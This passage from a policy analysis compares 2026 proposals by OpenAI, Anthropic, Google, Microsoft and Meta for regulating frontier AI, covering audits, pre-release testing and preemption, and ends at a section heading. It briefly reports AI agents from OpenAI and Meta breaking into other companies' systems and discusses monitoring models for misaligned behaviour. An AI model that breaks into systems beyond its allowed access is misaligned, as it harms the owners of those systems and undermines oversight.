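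The blogger thezvi doubts that the missing veto would matter much in an emergency. He argues that if CAISI's results were alarming enough, the national security agencies would step in with or without specific authority, and the labs would cooperate. He may be right, but officials would then act without published criteria or a clear route of appeal, and political interference would be easier than under Anthropic's proposal, which limits the agency to four listed violations.

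Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would prevent an underfunded agency from blocking models by being slow. But Khan points out that the system would constrain developers least when CAISI had the least capacity, and proposes a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. A statute would also need to pause the time limit whenever a developer was slow to provide access, so that the developer couldn't gain from its own delay.

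**The procurement condition.** Under the blueprint, federal agencies could not run a frontier system on government devices unless it had undergone a recognized safety evaluation. In sensitive settings, they also could not buy products that relied on an unevaluated model. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline could therefore sell it to the public but not to much of the government, at least until a recognized evaluator had examined it. This restriction would give companies a commercial reason to want the testing finished. Khan considers the condition one of the blueprint's more enforceable parts because the government already controls its purchasing, but warns that it could steer agencies towards a few established companies.

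OpenAI would also require periodic technical assessments by private organizations certified by CAISI, because testing at release would miss powerful models that a company uses only internally. The assessors would examine progress towards recursive self-improvement, internal use of highly capable models, security, monitoring, and whether the safeguards work. This goes beyond a compliance audit to independent evaluation of risk, so OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on who should judge the danger than on what should happen next. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would publish their conclusions and an agency could act on them, whereas under OpenAI's, assessors would report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers.

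### Copying from state to state

OpenAI's plan for getting such a law is what it calls *reverse federalism*: states pass matching laws first, and Congress then adopts the common version. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, made the case for it in July. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. He wants each state law to contain three core elements:

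- a safety framework, with published risk assessments and results;
- reports of serious safety incidents;
- independent audits.

If enough states passed these laws, they would create a national standard in practice even if Congress did nothing. Lehane argues that the size and influence of the states involved should also make a federal law easier to pass. The blueprint would then have Congress preempt state laws on the same frontier risks but leave states free to legislate on matters such as child protection, electricity and AI education.

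Lehane warns against two departures from the plan. "Policy creep" is adding duties that differ from state to state. He says these duties are hard for regulators to enforce, confuse consumers, and use up money that would be better spent on safety, especially at start-ups. "Mission creep" is giving states jobs that involve national security or highly technical reviews, for which they lack the classified systems and specialist staff.

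The argument about staff and classified systems is a good reason to leave tests such as those for biological weapons capability to federal experts, but it doesn't apply to state rules on disclosure or audit, which need neither. The argument about start-ups is weaker because the states' revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heavier duties.

The California, New York and Illinois laws are also less alike than the plan suggests. Only the Illinois law has all three of Lehane's core elements, because it requires an audit. Lehane acknowledges the difference, writing that Illinois "complemented" the other two laws. In effect, he is asking other states to copy Illinois, which is more demanding than asking them to copy California.

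The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced lab already does everything OpenAI wants the law to require, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. This gives reason to be wary of OpenAI's motives, but it does not answer Anthropic's argument for SB 53, that a legal duty stops competitors from cutting back. How much the rules would burden a newcomer depends on the threshold, which OpenAI has left to Congress.

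### From June to November

The *OpenAI public policy agenda* (OpenAI, 2026), dated June 3, lists the same program alongside other priorities, including child safety, jobs and data centers. It supports the three state laws, mandatory CAISI evaluations and eventual preemption. It also says policymakers should start considering more ambitious ideas, including international bodies and "model containment playbooks", which are plans for dealing with a dangerous model.

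OpenAI was asking for more by September 9, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the handful of well-resourced labs at the frontier. He wrote that recent gains in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some bills it had not previously endorsed.

The post also proposed broader incident rules. If a model broke through another organization's security during development or evaluation, and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing. This would cover attacks during testing, which the June wording appears to omit. Lehane also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that violates human intentions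 or set limits, and to demonstrate that their safeguards work.

Lehane endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. His support for SB 813 contrasted with his warning eight weeks earlier against giving states highly technical work. He still preferred federal assessments, but wrote that California could help establish the rules until Congress acted.

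OpenAI's position changed most on the pace of AI development. In June, it wanted CAISI to inform policymakers about that pace. In September, Lehane wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. He did not propose an agency to enforce them, and OpenAI's promise to stop when the risk is unacceptable still depends on its own safety framework.

In another essay on November 4, Lehane called for what Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* describes as "mechanisms to restrict or shut down potentially dangerous AI systems". If a public body could use those mechanisms against a developer's wishes, OpenAI has moved most of the way to Anthropic's position, but if only the developer could use them, OpenAI's position has changed little since June. Jolyen's account does not make clear which Lehane meant.

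### OpenAI's record on bills

In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required assessments of catastrophic risk and the ability to shut a model down, as Jolyen notes. In March 2025 the company proposed to the federal government that companies that voluntarily let a federal institute review their models would receive liability protections and freedom from state rules on frontier model security. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Lehane on the incentive: "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

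OpenAI's 2026 blueprint keeps the preemption of state rules but changes what companies would give in return. Review would be compulsory instead of voluntary, companies would be audited every year, and OpenAI no longer asks for general protection from liability. The company also now wants federal law to incorporate the state rules, whereas in 2025 it wanted federal law to exempt it from them.

Lehane's September post lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that OpenAI "has supported", along with independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. The list gives no dates, and a company risks much less by praising a law after it has passed than by arguing for a bill that might fail. The evidence of support is strongest for SB 315, because OpenAI endorsed it and also testified for it while legislators were still working on the text.

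OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In mid-September, Lehane told one of its sponsors that OpenAI could support its requirement that the largest developers admit independent verification organizations. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), citing a Politico report, described this as the company's first support for a specific federal mandate of that kind.

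OpenAI backed only "parts" of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Later that month Altman signed a White House accord that also provides for external auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. In November Trahan announced a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would move the bill away from the single national framework in OpenAI's blueprint.

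These company positions are separate from the political spending of OpenAI's executives. An executive's personal donation to a political committee does not commit OpenAI to that committee's aims, and executives do not have to fund supporters of a bill because OpenAI endorses it. However, the donations and the company's positions can conflict, and a legislator may give more weight to the money. When thezvi welcomed the blueprint, he made his approval conditional on the political action committees that OpenAI supports also adopting its position.

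### Do the methods and assessors exist?

Khan's main criticism is that the blueprint lists duties that have to be carried out in order, and the early steps are missing. It would require companies to evaluate loss of control and recursive self-improvement, but there is no agreed way to measure either. It would also require qualified auditors, and hardly any exist. The problem is much worse for some provisions than for others.

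| Provision | What Congress could use now | What someone must still build |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | Published company frameworks, SB 53, the European Code | Common contents, and someone to rule on disputed redactions |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 and older corporate whistleblower laws | A definition of "severe risk" |
| Incident reports | State definitions and deadlines | A federal definition, deadline and recipient |
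| Yearly compliance audit | Each developer's framework, the Illinois law | Common standards and enough qualified auditors |
| CAISI tests before release | Voluntary testing agreements | Agreed methods, specialist staff and classified computing |
| Periodic technical assessments | Very little | Measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors |
| Procurement condition | The government's control of its own purchasing | A recognized evaluation |

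Even agreeing on a definition can take years. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

OpenAI has used "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. In June it said it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, and described the term as AI accelerating AI development. In September Lehane wrote that AI was accelerating parts of OpenAI's research, but that this "is not recursive self-improvement". Lawmakers who wanted companies to report progress towards recursive self-improvement would have to choose between these meanings.

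OpenAI's blueprint addresses part of the criticism. It says CAISI should take on new duties gradually, with the money and staff to carry them out, and compulsory testing should begin only when CAISI is ready. It would also authorize CAISI to fund new assessment organizations, and Lehane's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 is a practical attempt to start that work in California. The compliance audit needs less new science than the rest because it does not judge the danger itself.

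But no one would be responsible for deciding when CAISI is ready, so compulsory testing might never begin. Funding could delay it. A House draft implied about $100 million a year, and Khan expects the main difficulties to be competing with the labs for experts and setting up classified computing, rather than paying for the computing power to run the tests.

The blueprint does not consider having government staff assess frontier labs directly, which would be quicker than waiting for a certified private industry to develop. Khan counts roughly five such labs, few enough for this approach. OpenAI could reply that five labs may produce many model versions and internal systems, and Khan grants that the volume could grow. Direct assessment still seems the better way to begin, since CAISI needs to hire testers under either plan.

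Khan also worries about who will shape the tests, because CAISI would develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the frontier developers and rely partly on data they supply. Much of the expertise is in those companies, so excluding them would make the tests worse. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their content. OpenAI could accept all of this without changing the rest of its plan.

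The timing of preemption is harder to settle. Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to build its tests. Developers could then be free of the state rules before the federal ones worked. OpenAI's blueprint calls for preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean either once Congress has passed the law or once CAISI is testing models. A bill could remove the doubt by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating.

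## Google and Microsoft: certification, process audits and licensing

OpenAI's plan depends on Congress giving CAISI enough money and staff. Google proposes a private regulator instead, which the leading developers would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers would declare to this regulator that they had followed their own safety frameworks. In 2023 Microsoft asked for a much stricter rule requiring a government license for each advanced model, but its leaders have since supported a plan close to Google's.

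### A private regulator under federal supervision

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the proposal on June 25, 2026. Pielemeier and colleagues call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization, which could mislead, because FARO would not be part of the government.

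The industry would pay for FARO, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department supervise it. FARO would work with government experts on standards for building, testing and deploying the most advanced models. It would not replace the programs that give national security agencies early access to some of these models. Google already takes part in government testing. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and Microsoft reached voluntary agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to AI CERTs' *AI Policy*. In November, Google publicized its work with the government on pre-release testing of Gemini 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

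Google argues that a private body, FARO, could pay computer scientists market salaries, employ people with security clearances, and update its standards faster than Congress can amend a statute. Events at CAISI give this argument some support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported in July that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A private body would be less exposed to such political fights but more exposed to pressure from the companies that fund it.

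Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google would accept the states' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point, but it considers compute a poor measure of risk. It wants FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology to promptly replace the threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

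Google's test omits loss of control, which the state laws cover. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers misalignment and the use of AI in machine learning research. FARO could add these risks later, but as written, Google's proposal would have the national regulator define the frontier by fewer risks than Google itself tracks.

### The declaration before release

Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its published framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Google does not define "materially new", so a developer might avoid the duty by presenting a much stronger model as an update.

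Google also does not say what would happen if a developer made a false declaration or released a model without making one. It says the existing regulators on which it bases FARO "write and enforce binding rules on their members". This implies that FARO could discipline a developer, but Google lists no fines, suspensions or bans. Anthropic's framework includes civil penalties for a materially false certificate.

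Google writes that FARO could "verify" safety practices before a launch, which can be read in two ways. If FARO's staff would check each declaration against evidence and could reject it, Google is proposing a form of release approval. If they would only confirm that the declaration had arrived, a developer could lie and still launch the model. The main chance to catch the lie would then be the next yearly audit, when the model might already have been on sale for most of a year.

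In the invented example of the ten simulated networks, the company could truthfully declare that it had followed its framework, because the model broke into two networks in the company's own test, below the limit of three. The outside evaluator's result of seven would make the declaration false only if the company's test fell short of "appropriate standards". Until FARO adopted such standards, the company would largely decide what was appropriate.

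### The yearly process audit

Google proposes that "well-established professional audit organizations" examine each developer every year and report to FARO. At first they would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois bill, said that both large international accounting firms and small specialist ones could do such work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

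It is less clear whether the audits would be compulsory, as they are in Illinois. Google writes that developers "could" hire auditors while they wait for national benchmarks, and Walker (2026) called the audits "voluntary" when announcing the proposal in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

Google wants three protections for the companies under audit:

- **Standardized reviews:** auditors would work from a predefined, focused set of documents, such as model cards, to keep audits consistent and reduce the risk of leaking intellectual property.
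- **Remediation:** a company could address the auditor's findings and present a plan for correcting problems before the auditor finalized the report.
- **Confidentiality:** final reports would go only to FARO.

There is a reasonable case for each of these. Auditors in other fields often show a draft to the company first so it can correct mistakes, and a published list of security weaknesses could help someone steal a model. But together they could mean that an audit finds little and the public can't read it. A model card contains the company's own account of its tests, but the auditor in the example needed the test logs and the records of who approved the release. She could see them only if they were in the predefined set. If the company then fixed a problem before the report was final, FARO might never learn that the company had broken its framework, unless the rules required the auditor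 to record her first findings as well. A public summary with redactions, like those the states allow in transparency reports, would protect security without hiding the result from everyone outside FARO.

A developer could also pass a process audit by changing its framework beforehand. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital fairness* argues that Gemini 3 Pro may have reached a cybersecurity threshold in Google's February 2025 framework, but that Google changed the threshold's definition in September, two months before releasing the model. A process auditor who checked the release against the September version could have approved it even if the model had reached the February threshold.

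### Google's reasons for starting with process

Google says it would eventually go further, and developers could have to submit their models to substantive audits once FARO had adopted and validated technical standards. Independent auditors would judge the models against those standards. Google wants to wait because there is no agreement yet on what the standards should be. In a July interview on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Walker asked, "What does good look like for these tools?" (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

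Google's paper refers to the *Collingridge dilemma*, the problem that governments can regulate a new technology too early, before they understand it, or too late. Google proposes process audits for the early period. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise before anyone has established how dangerous the technology is.

The lack of agreed standards is a good reason not to fail a model on a contested test, but a weaker reason to keep outside evaluators away from the model, since they can test it and publish what they find without a pass mark, as Anthropic proposes. Google also gives no date or condition for moving from process audits to substantive ones. FARO would decide when its standards were ready, and its board would include representatives of the companies that would face the stricter audits.

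Google never argues directly against a government power to block releases. It presents FARO as a middle way between "innovation-halting regulation and the Wild West", and stresses "speed to market in a global race". The interviewer, Kevin Frazier, asked Walker why he would not support a kill switch after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Walker replied that lighter regulation would keep American models at the cutting edge, and that government laboratories would still test for the most extreme risks. He wanted developers to build safe models so that no one reached the "break glass moment". His answer did not explain what the government should do if prevention fails.

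A better argument for certification is that companies know in advance what they have to do. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model about a month earlier showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. A rule that lets a company proceed once it meets published conditions protects it from such decisions. Anthropic also seeks predictability, by limiting its proposed agency to four listed violations, so a regulator can be predictable and still have the power to block.

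### A stricter version from Google DeepMind

In mid-July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published his own plan for an industry-funded standards body. Its own staff would test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. According to the essay, as quoted by TechCentral, developers could at first choose whether to submit a model for review, up to 30 days before its release. Once the tests had proved effective, models "would be required to pass" them before deployment in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and open models but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

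If models had to pass the test before release, the private body running it could block releases, though it would have to follow a set protocol. In the example, a model that broke into seven networks could fail, whatever limit its developer had chosen. Hassabis's plan is therefore closer to Anthropic's than Google's paper is. According to the news site Axios, cited by TechCentral, the heads of the laboratories now disagree mainly about who should hold this authority. It is unclear whether Google itself has adopted the compulsory stage. In the interview two weeks later, Walker described an organization that could assess models and confirm that they met its standards, which sounds more like Hassabis's testing than a developer's own declaration.

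Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, according to Kahn, and wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a body of this kind under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. By October the White House and some of the leading AI companies had released a joint commitment. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described it as a voluntary document that charts a path towards self-regulation.

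### The comparison with financial regulation

Google compares FARO with private regulators in several fields, including the electricity grid and the legal profession. Most of the debate has been about one of them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers and their firms. The firms pay for FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. FINRA writes rules for the firms and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because a brokerage generally has to be a member to deal with the public. FARO could make an equivalent threat only if a developer needed its approval, or at least membership in good standing, to sell a model.

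FINRA's known weakness is leniency towards the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly accused it of favoring brokerages over investors, and Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none, but SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases and so may gain from finding fault with FINRA, but it based its count on public records.

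FARO would be harder to keep strict than FINRA. FINRA has thousands of member firms, whereas FARO might have only a handful, so it would depend more on the money and cooperation of each one. FARO's work would also be harder to check. SLCG could examine FINRA's work using public information on customer complaints and regulatory actions, but the audit reports under Google's plan would be confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice if FARO became lenient.

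Frazier raised the opposite concern with Walker, that the SEC has tightened its control over FINRA and that FARO might also become a slow government agency. Walker answered that FARO's designers should learn from existing bodies about boards, tools and incentives, but he proposed no specific protection against either danger. Hassabis's majority-independent board would help prevent leniency, but in its paper Google promises only a "combination" of independent and industry directors.

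### Microsoft's licensing plan and what followed

According to Pielemeier and colleagues' summary, Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) proposed a new regulator that would license the deployment of advanced models and the data centers used to train them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs and publish annual transparency reports. Outside testing would be part of licensing, not a separate audit. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disengage an AI system that misbehaved.

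Unlike Google's certification, a license requires the developer to wait for permission. In the example, a licensing body could refuse to approve the model until stronger safeguards reduced break-ins, even though the company had met its own limit. Licensing is therefore stricter than Anthropic's 2026 framework, which has no such wait. It would also have applied to Microsoft twice, as a developer and as the owner of one of the largest cloud businesses, though a company of its size could afford the licenses more easily than a new competitor.

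Microsoft's statements have varied in the three years since the blueprint. TechStory, citing the Financial Times, reported that Microsoft was among the technology companies that lobbied the Senate in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, publicly disagreed with the ban, arguing that regulation and reliability controls can speed up progress in the field. The ban failed. If it had passed, it would probably have prevented SB 53 and the laws that followed.

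In February 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a summit in India that AI companies don't need laws to do the right thing (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). He was speaking about child safety and the future of work, so the remark does not show that Microsoft had given up on rules for catastrophic risk. In a July interview, he said that everyone hesitates to call for regulation, but complained that the US already has "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that "without rules, businesses can't plan" (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *The problem with US AI policy*).

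Later that month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, endorsed Hassabis's plan. Nadella said the aim was to promote innovation and choice "while avoiding any one model drop that breaks the world". Their endorsement is the closest thing to a current Microsoft position on release decisions. The plan's compulsory stage has the same basic effect as a license, since a model that failed could not go on sale, but an industry-funded body would decide instead of a government one. Microsoft has not said whether it now prefers that arrangement or thinks it is the most Washington would accept.

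### Their records on bills

Google writes that it has "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", but does not name a bill. Its record in California makes the claim hard to check. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) found that Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and had publicly stated a position on only one, a bill on age verification. If Google supported SB 53 before it became law, it probably did so in private. Microsoft does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53 either.

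Trade associations stated their positions more openly. A California State Assembly analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as opposed unless it was amended. According to The Markup, Google pays the California Chamber of Commerce, among other groups, to influence legislators on its behalf. This does not show that Google asked the California Chamber to oppose the bill as written.

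Google did not immediately reply when a reporter asked for its view of SB 315 after the Illinois House vote, according to the article republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. Microsoft again seems to have said nothing publicly. The associations TechNet and NetChoice objected to the compulsory audit. Google published its own proposal for yearly audits 11 days before the governor signed the bill, so by then it accepted outside checks on compliance in principle, whatever it thought of the Illinois version.

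Google's and Microsoft's positions are clearest in Europe, where both signed the Code of Practice. This committed them, with some exceptions, to outside testing of their riskiest models, although no one has settled what score a safe model should get. Google wants standards to be agreed before American developers face a comparable check.

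## Objections to mandatory audit and release review: Meta, the trade associations and others

Google wants to postpone outside assessment of its models until the industry has agreed on standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects to a compulsory wait before release because he thinks it could make the world less safe. The trade associations have focused on the yearly compliance audit in Illinois, which does not delay releases, and argue that nobody is yet qualified to carry it out. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, fear that a few large laboratories will write the rules for everybody else.

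### Zuckerberg's case against a fixed wait

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg argues that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence", because people's values conflict and any single dominant AI would have to favor some people over others. He expects safety to come from many people and companies having very capable AI and keeping one another in check. He argues that if only one person had an AI with superhuman hacking skills, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, system owners would use theirs to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons.

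He also worries about foreign rivals. He writes that companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". In his view, a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models pull ahead.

Zuckerberg proposes that leading developers give the government partly trained versions of new models (intermediate checkpoints) and lend it technical staff. Officials could then start repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure while the company was still training the model. He prefers this to "a rigid process and review timeline that is followed in all cases". Pielemeier and colleagues write that he rejects the premise of review before release. This slightly overstates his objection, which is to a wait that applies whatever the circumstances. He offers the checkpoints for government "use and review", and concedes that when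 American laboratories are well ahead, "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions".

Early access to checkpoints would be useful, and it would come sooner than under Demis Hassabis's plan, which asks for models up to 30 days before release. But later training can add abilities that a checkpoint lacks, and the company may still be working on the safeguards. In the invented example of the ten simulated networks, government testers might see a checkpoint break into two and never learn that the finished model could break into seven. Even if they did learn it, Zuckerberg's proposal would give them no say over the release.

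Zuckerberg does not estimate how much harm a month's delay would do. Hassabis's plan allows at most 30 days for review, and some of that time could overlap with the company's own preparations for release. With the proposed early access to checkpoints, officials could also do much of the work before the 30 days began, which would make a short review less burdensome.

The argument about hacking also depends on timing. Giving everyone the same tool protects a hospital only if the hospital repairs its systems before an attacker uses the tool against them. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, because he thinks the government may need "some period of advantage" with new systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company.

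His answer is weaker on biological weapons, where wide access does not give defenders a matching advantage. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments and change course "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for such examples would be reasonable if the danger first appeared in small, survivable incidents, but the first serious example of an engineered disease could be a pandemic. According to Schweikert, Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI testified in Illinois that three leading developers had reported in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

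Recent events in Washington are stronger evidence against release review than the month's delay. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argues that the administration's "voluntary" testing program became a licensing system within weeks. The government cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to win approval. The staff of CAISI, the federal testing center, were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of this time. The author expected officials to refuse every request until someone wrote a standard.

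The same author thinks the risks are serious and that the government must act, but he complains about unwritten requirements. Anthropic's list of four violations would address this complaint better than Zuckerberg's "close proactive collaboration", under which a company might not know what officials expected until they objected.

### What Meta and xAI have accepted

Zuckerberg does favor review by a company's independent directors. Meta is giving its own the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He urges other companies to do something similar and thinks an industry-wide version would help. On paper, the directors' task is broader than the Illinois auditor's because they rule on the criteria as well as on compliance. But Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so he has a large say in who sits on the board.

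His essay does not mention outside audits, as Pielemeier and colleagues point out, and they also found it quiet on transparency reporting. Seven weeks later, Meta signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors but is voluntary.

The European Code of Practice was also voluntary, but Meta refused to sign it in 2025, calling it too restrictive. In his essay a year later, Zuckerberg objected more specifically to fixed steps before a release, and that objection would also apply to the Code.

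xAI made almost the opposite choice, signing only the safety and security chapter, with its duty to use outside evaluators. In Europe, at least, it objected less to outside testing than to duties about documentation and copyright.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has cautiously welcomed Hassabis's plan for a standards body, calling it "certainly a good starting point for discussions" in July, according to TechCentral. That does not commit him to the plan's compulsory stage. xAI also signed the White House accord, but in July TechCentral reported that the company was the only major frontier laboratory outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group.

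### Could anyone carry out the Illinois audit?

Amy Bos of the trade association NetChoice made the fullest case against the audit in SB 315. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told a House committee on May 26 that the bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none existed for the safety of frontier models. The bill also did not say how anyone would develop such standards or certify the auditors. On June 2, Bos asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit. She wrote that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties of up to $3 million.

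The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) followed on June 5 with *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). Its description of the lack of auditors matches Bos's almost word for word, so the two letters amount to one assessment of the market. CCIA wanted Illinois to find out first whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent and accountable, and whether it should license them. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also complained that there were too few auditors and no agreed standards, and asked Illinois to wait until other states had tried out their laws.

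The associations were right that no certified profession of frontier AI auditors existed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the law will help create one by acting as a "catalyst" for expertise and methods. This seems likely, because firms have little reason to train auditors before anyone has to buy an audit, and a study alone would not bring them customers. But the law does not guarantee that the new auditors will be good, and CCIA's questions about consistency and licensing still need answers.

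CCIA recommends following Virginia's approach. A new law there requires a state department to study whether independent verification organizations could assess AI systems against standards designed to prevent injury and property damage, and whether objective measures for this exist. But assessing systems in this way is harder than the compliance audit in Illinois. Even if Virginia found that nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is, an Illinois auditor could still check whether a company had run the tests it promised.

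Other laws already require outside audits of technology companies. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois requirement with those in the European Union's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on age-appropriate design. These laws show that a legislature can require such audits, but they cover online content and services, so they don't supply the expertise in dangerous capabilities that an AI auditor would need.

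**Subjective judgements.** TechNet, another trade association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. Its representative, Ninia Linero, was taking up a complaint by John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, who had said a week earlier that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. By the time Linero spoke on May 20, legislators had added rules on who could carry out an audit and what it should cover, Schweikert reports. The final text requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, which should largely meet Curran's objection.

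Each developer writes its own framework, so it largely determines how subjective its audit will be. An auditor needs little judgement to check a numerical promise, such as the limit of three networks in the invented example, but a great deal to decide whether safeguards were "robust". A developer can make the audit more objective by making clearer promises, although one that wants an easy audit has a reason to keep them vague.

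Bos also found some of the bill's terms vague. In her May testimony, she asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be "unreasonable" and whether a human had to review every decision for oversight to be "meaningful". She argued that an audit based on such terms would be "theater", but left this passage out of her letter to the governor. One of her examples, severe emotional distress to a child, falls outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition does depend on whether a human was meaningfully supervising the model. An auditor checking test records usually won't have to settle what that means, though a court might one day.

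Audits could expose sensitive information, because an auditor may need to see security plans and test results that a competitor or foreign intelligence service would want. Google raised this concern in its own proposal for audits. The Illinois amendments added protocols for protecting proprietary information, but no protocol removes the risk of giving more people access to it.

**Cost and investment.** Bos argued that the audit would take money from research, scare off investors and drive frontier developers out of Illinois. The $3 million penalty would be 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest companies above the $500 million threshold. Developers would gain little by moving researchers to another state, because the Act's registration duty also applies to companies that deploy or operate frontier models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that testing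 and auditing were "foundational safeguards" and modest relative to the scale of the technology. He was more concerned that such modest rules might become the long-term norm.

The associations' letters do not reliably show what individual companies want. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as partners, also wrote to Illinois opposing the bill. Google has since proposed yearly audits. NetChoice notes in its letters that they do not necessarily represent its members' views.

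### How New York lost its audit duty

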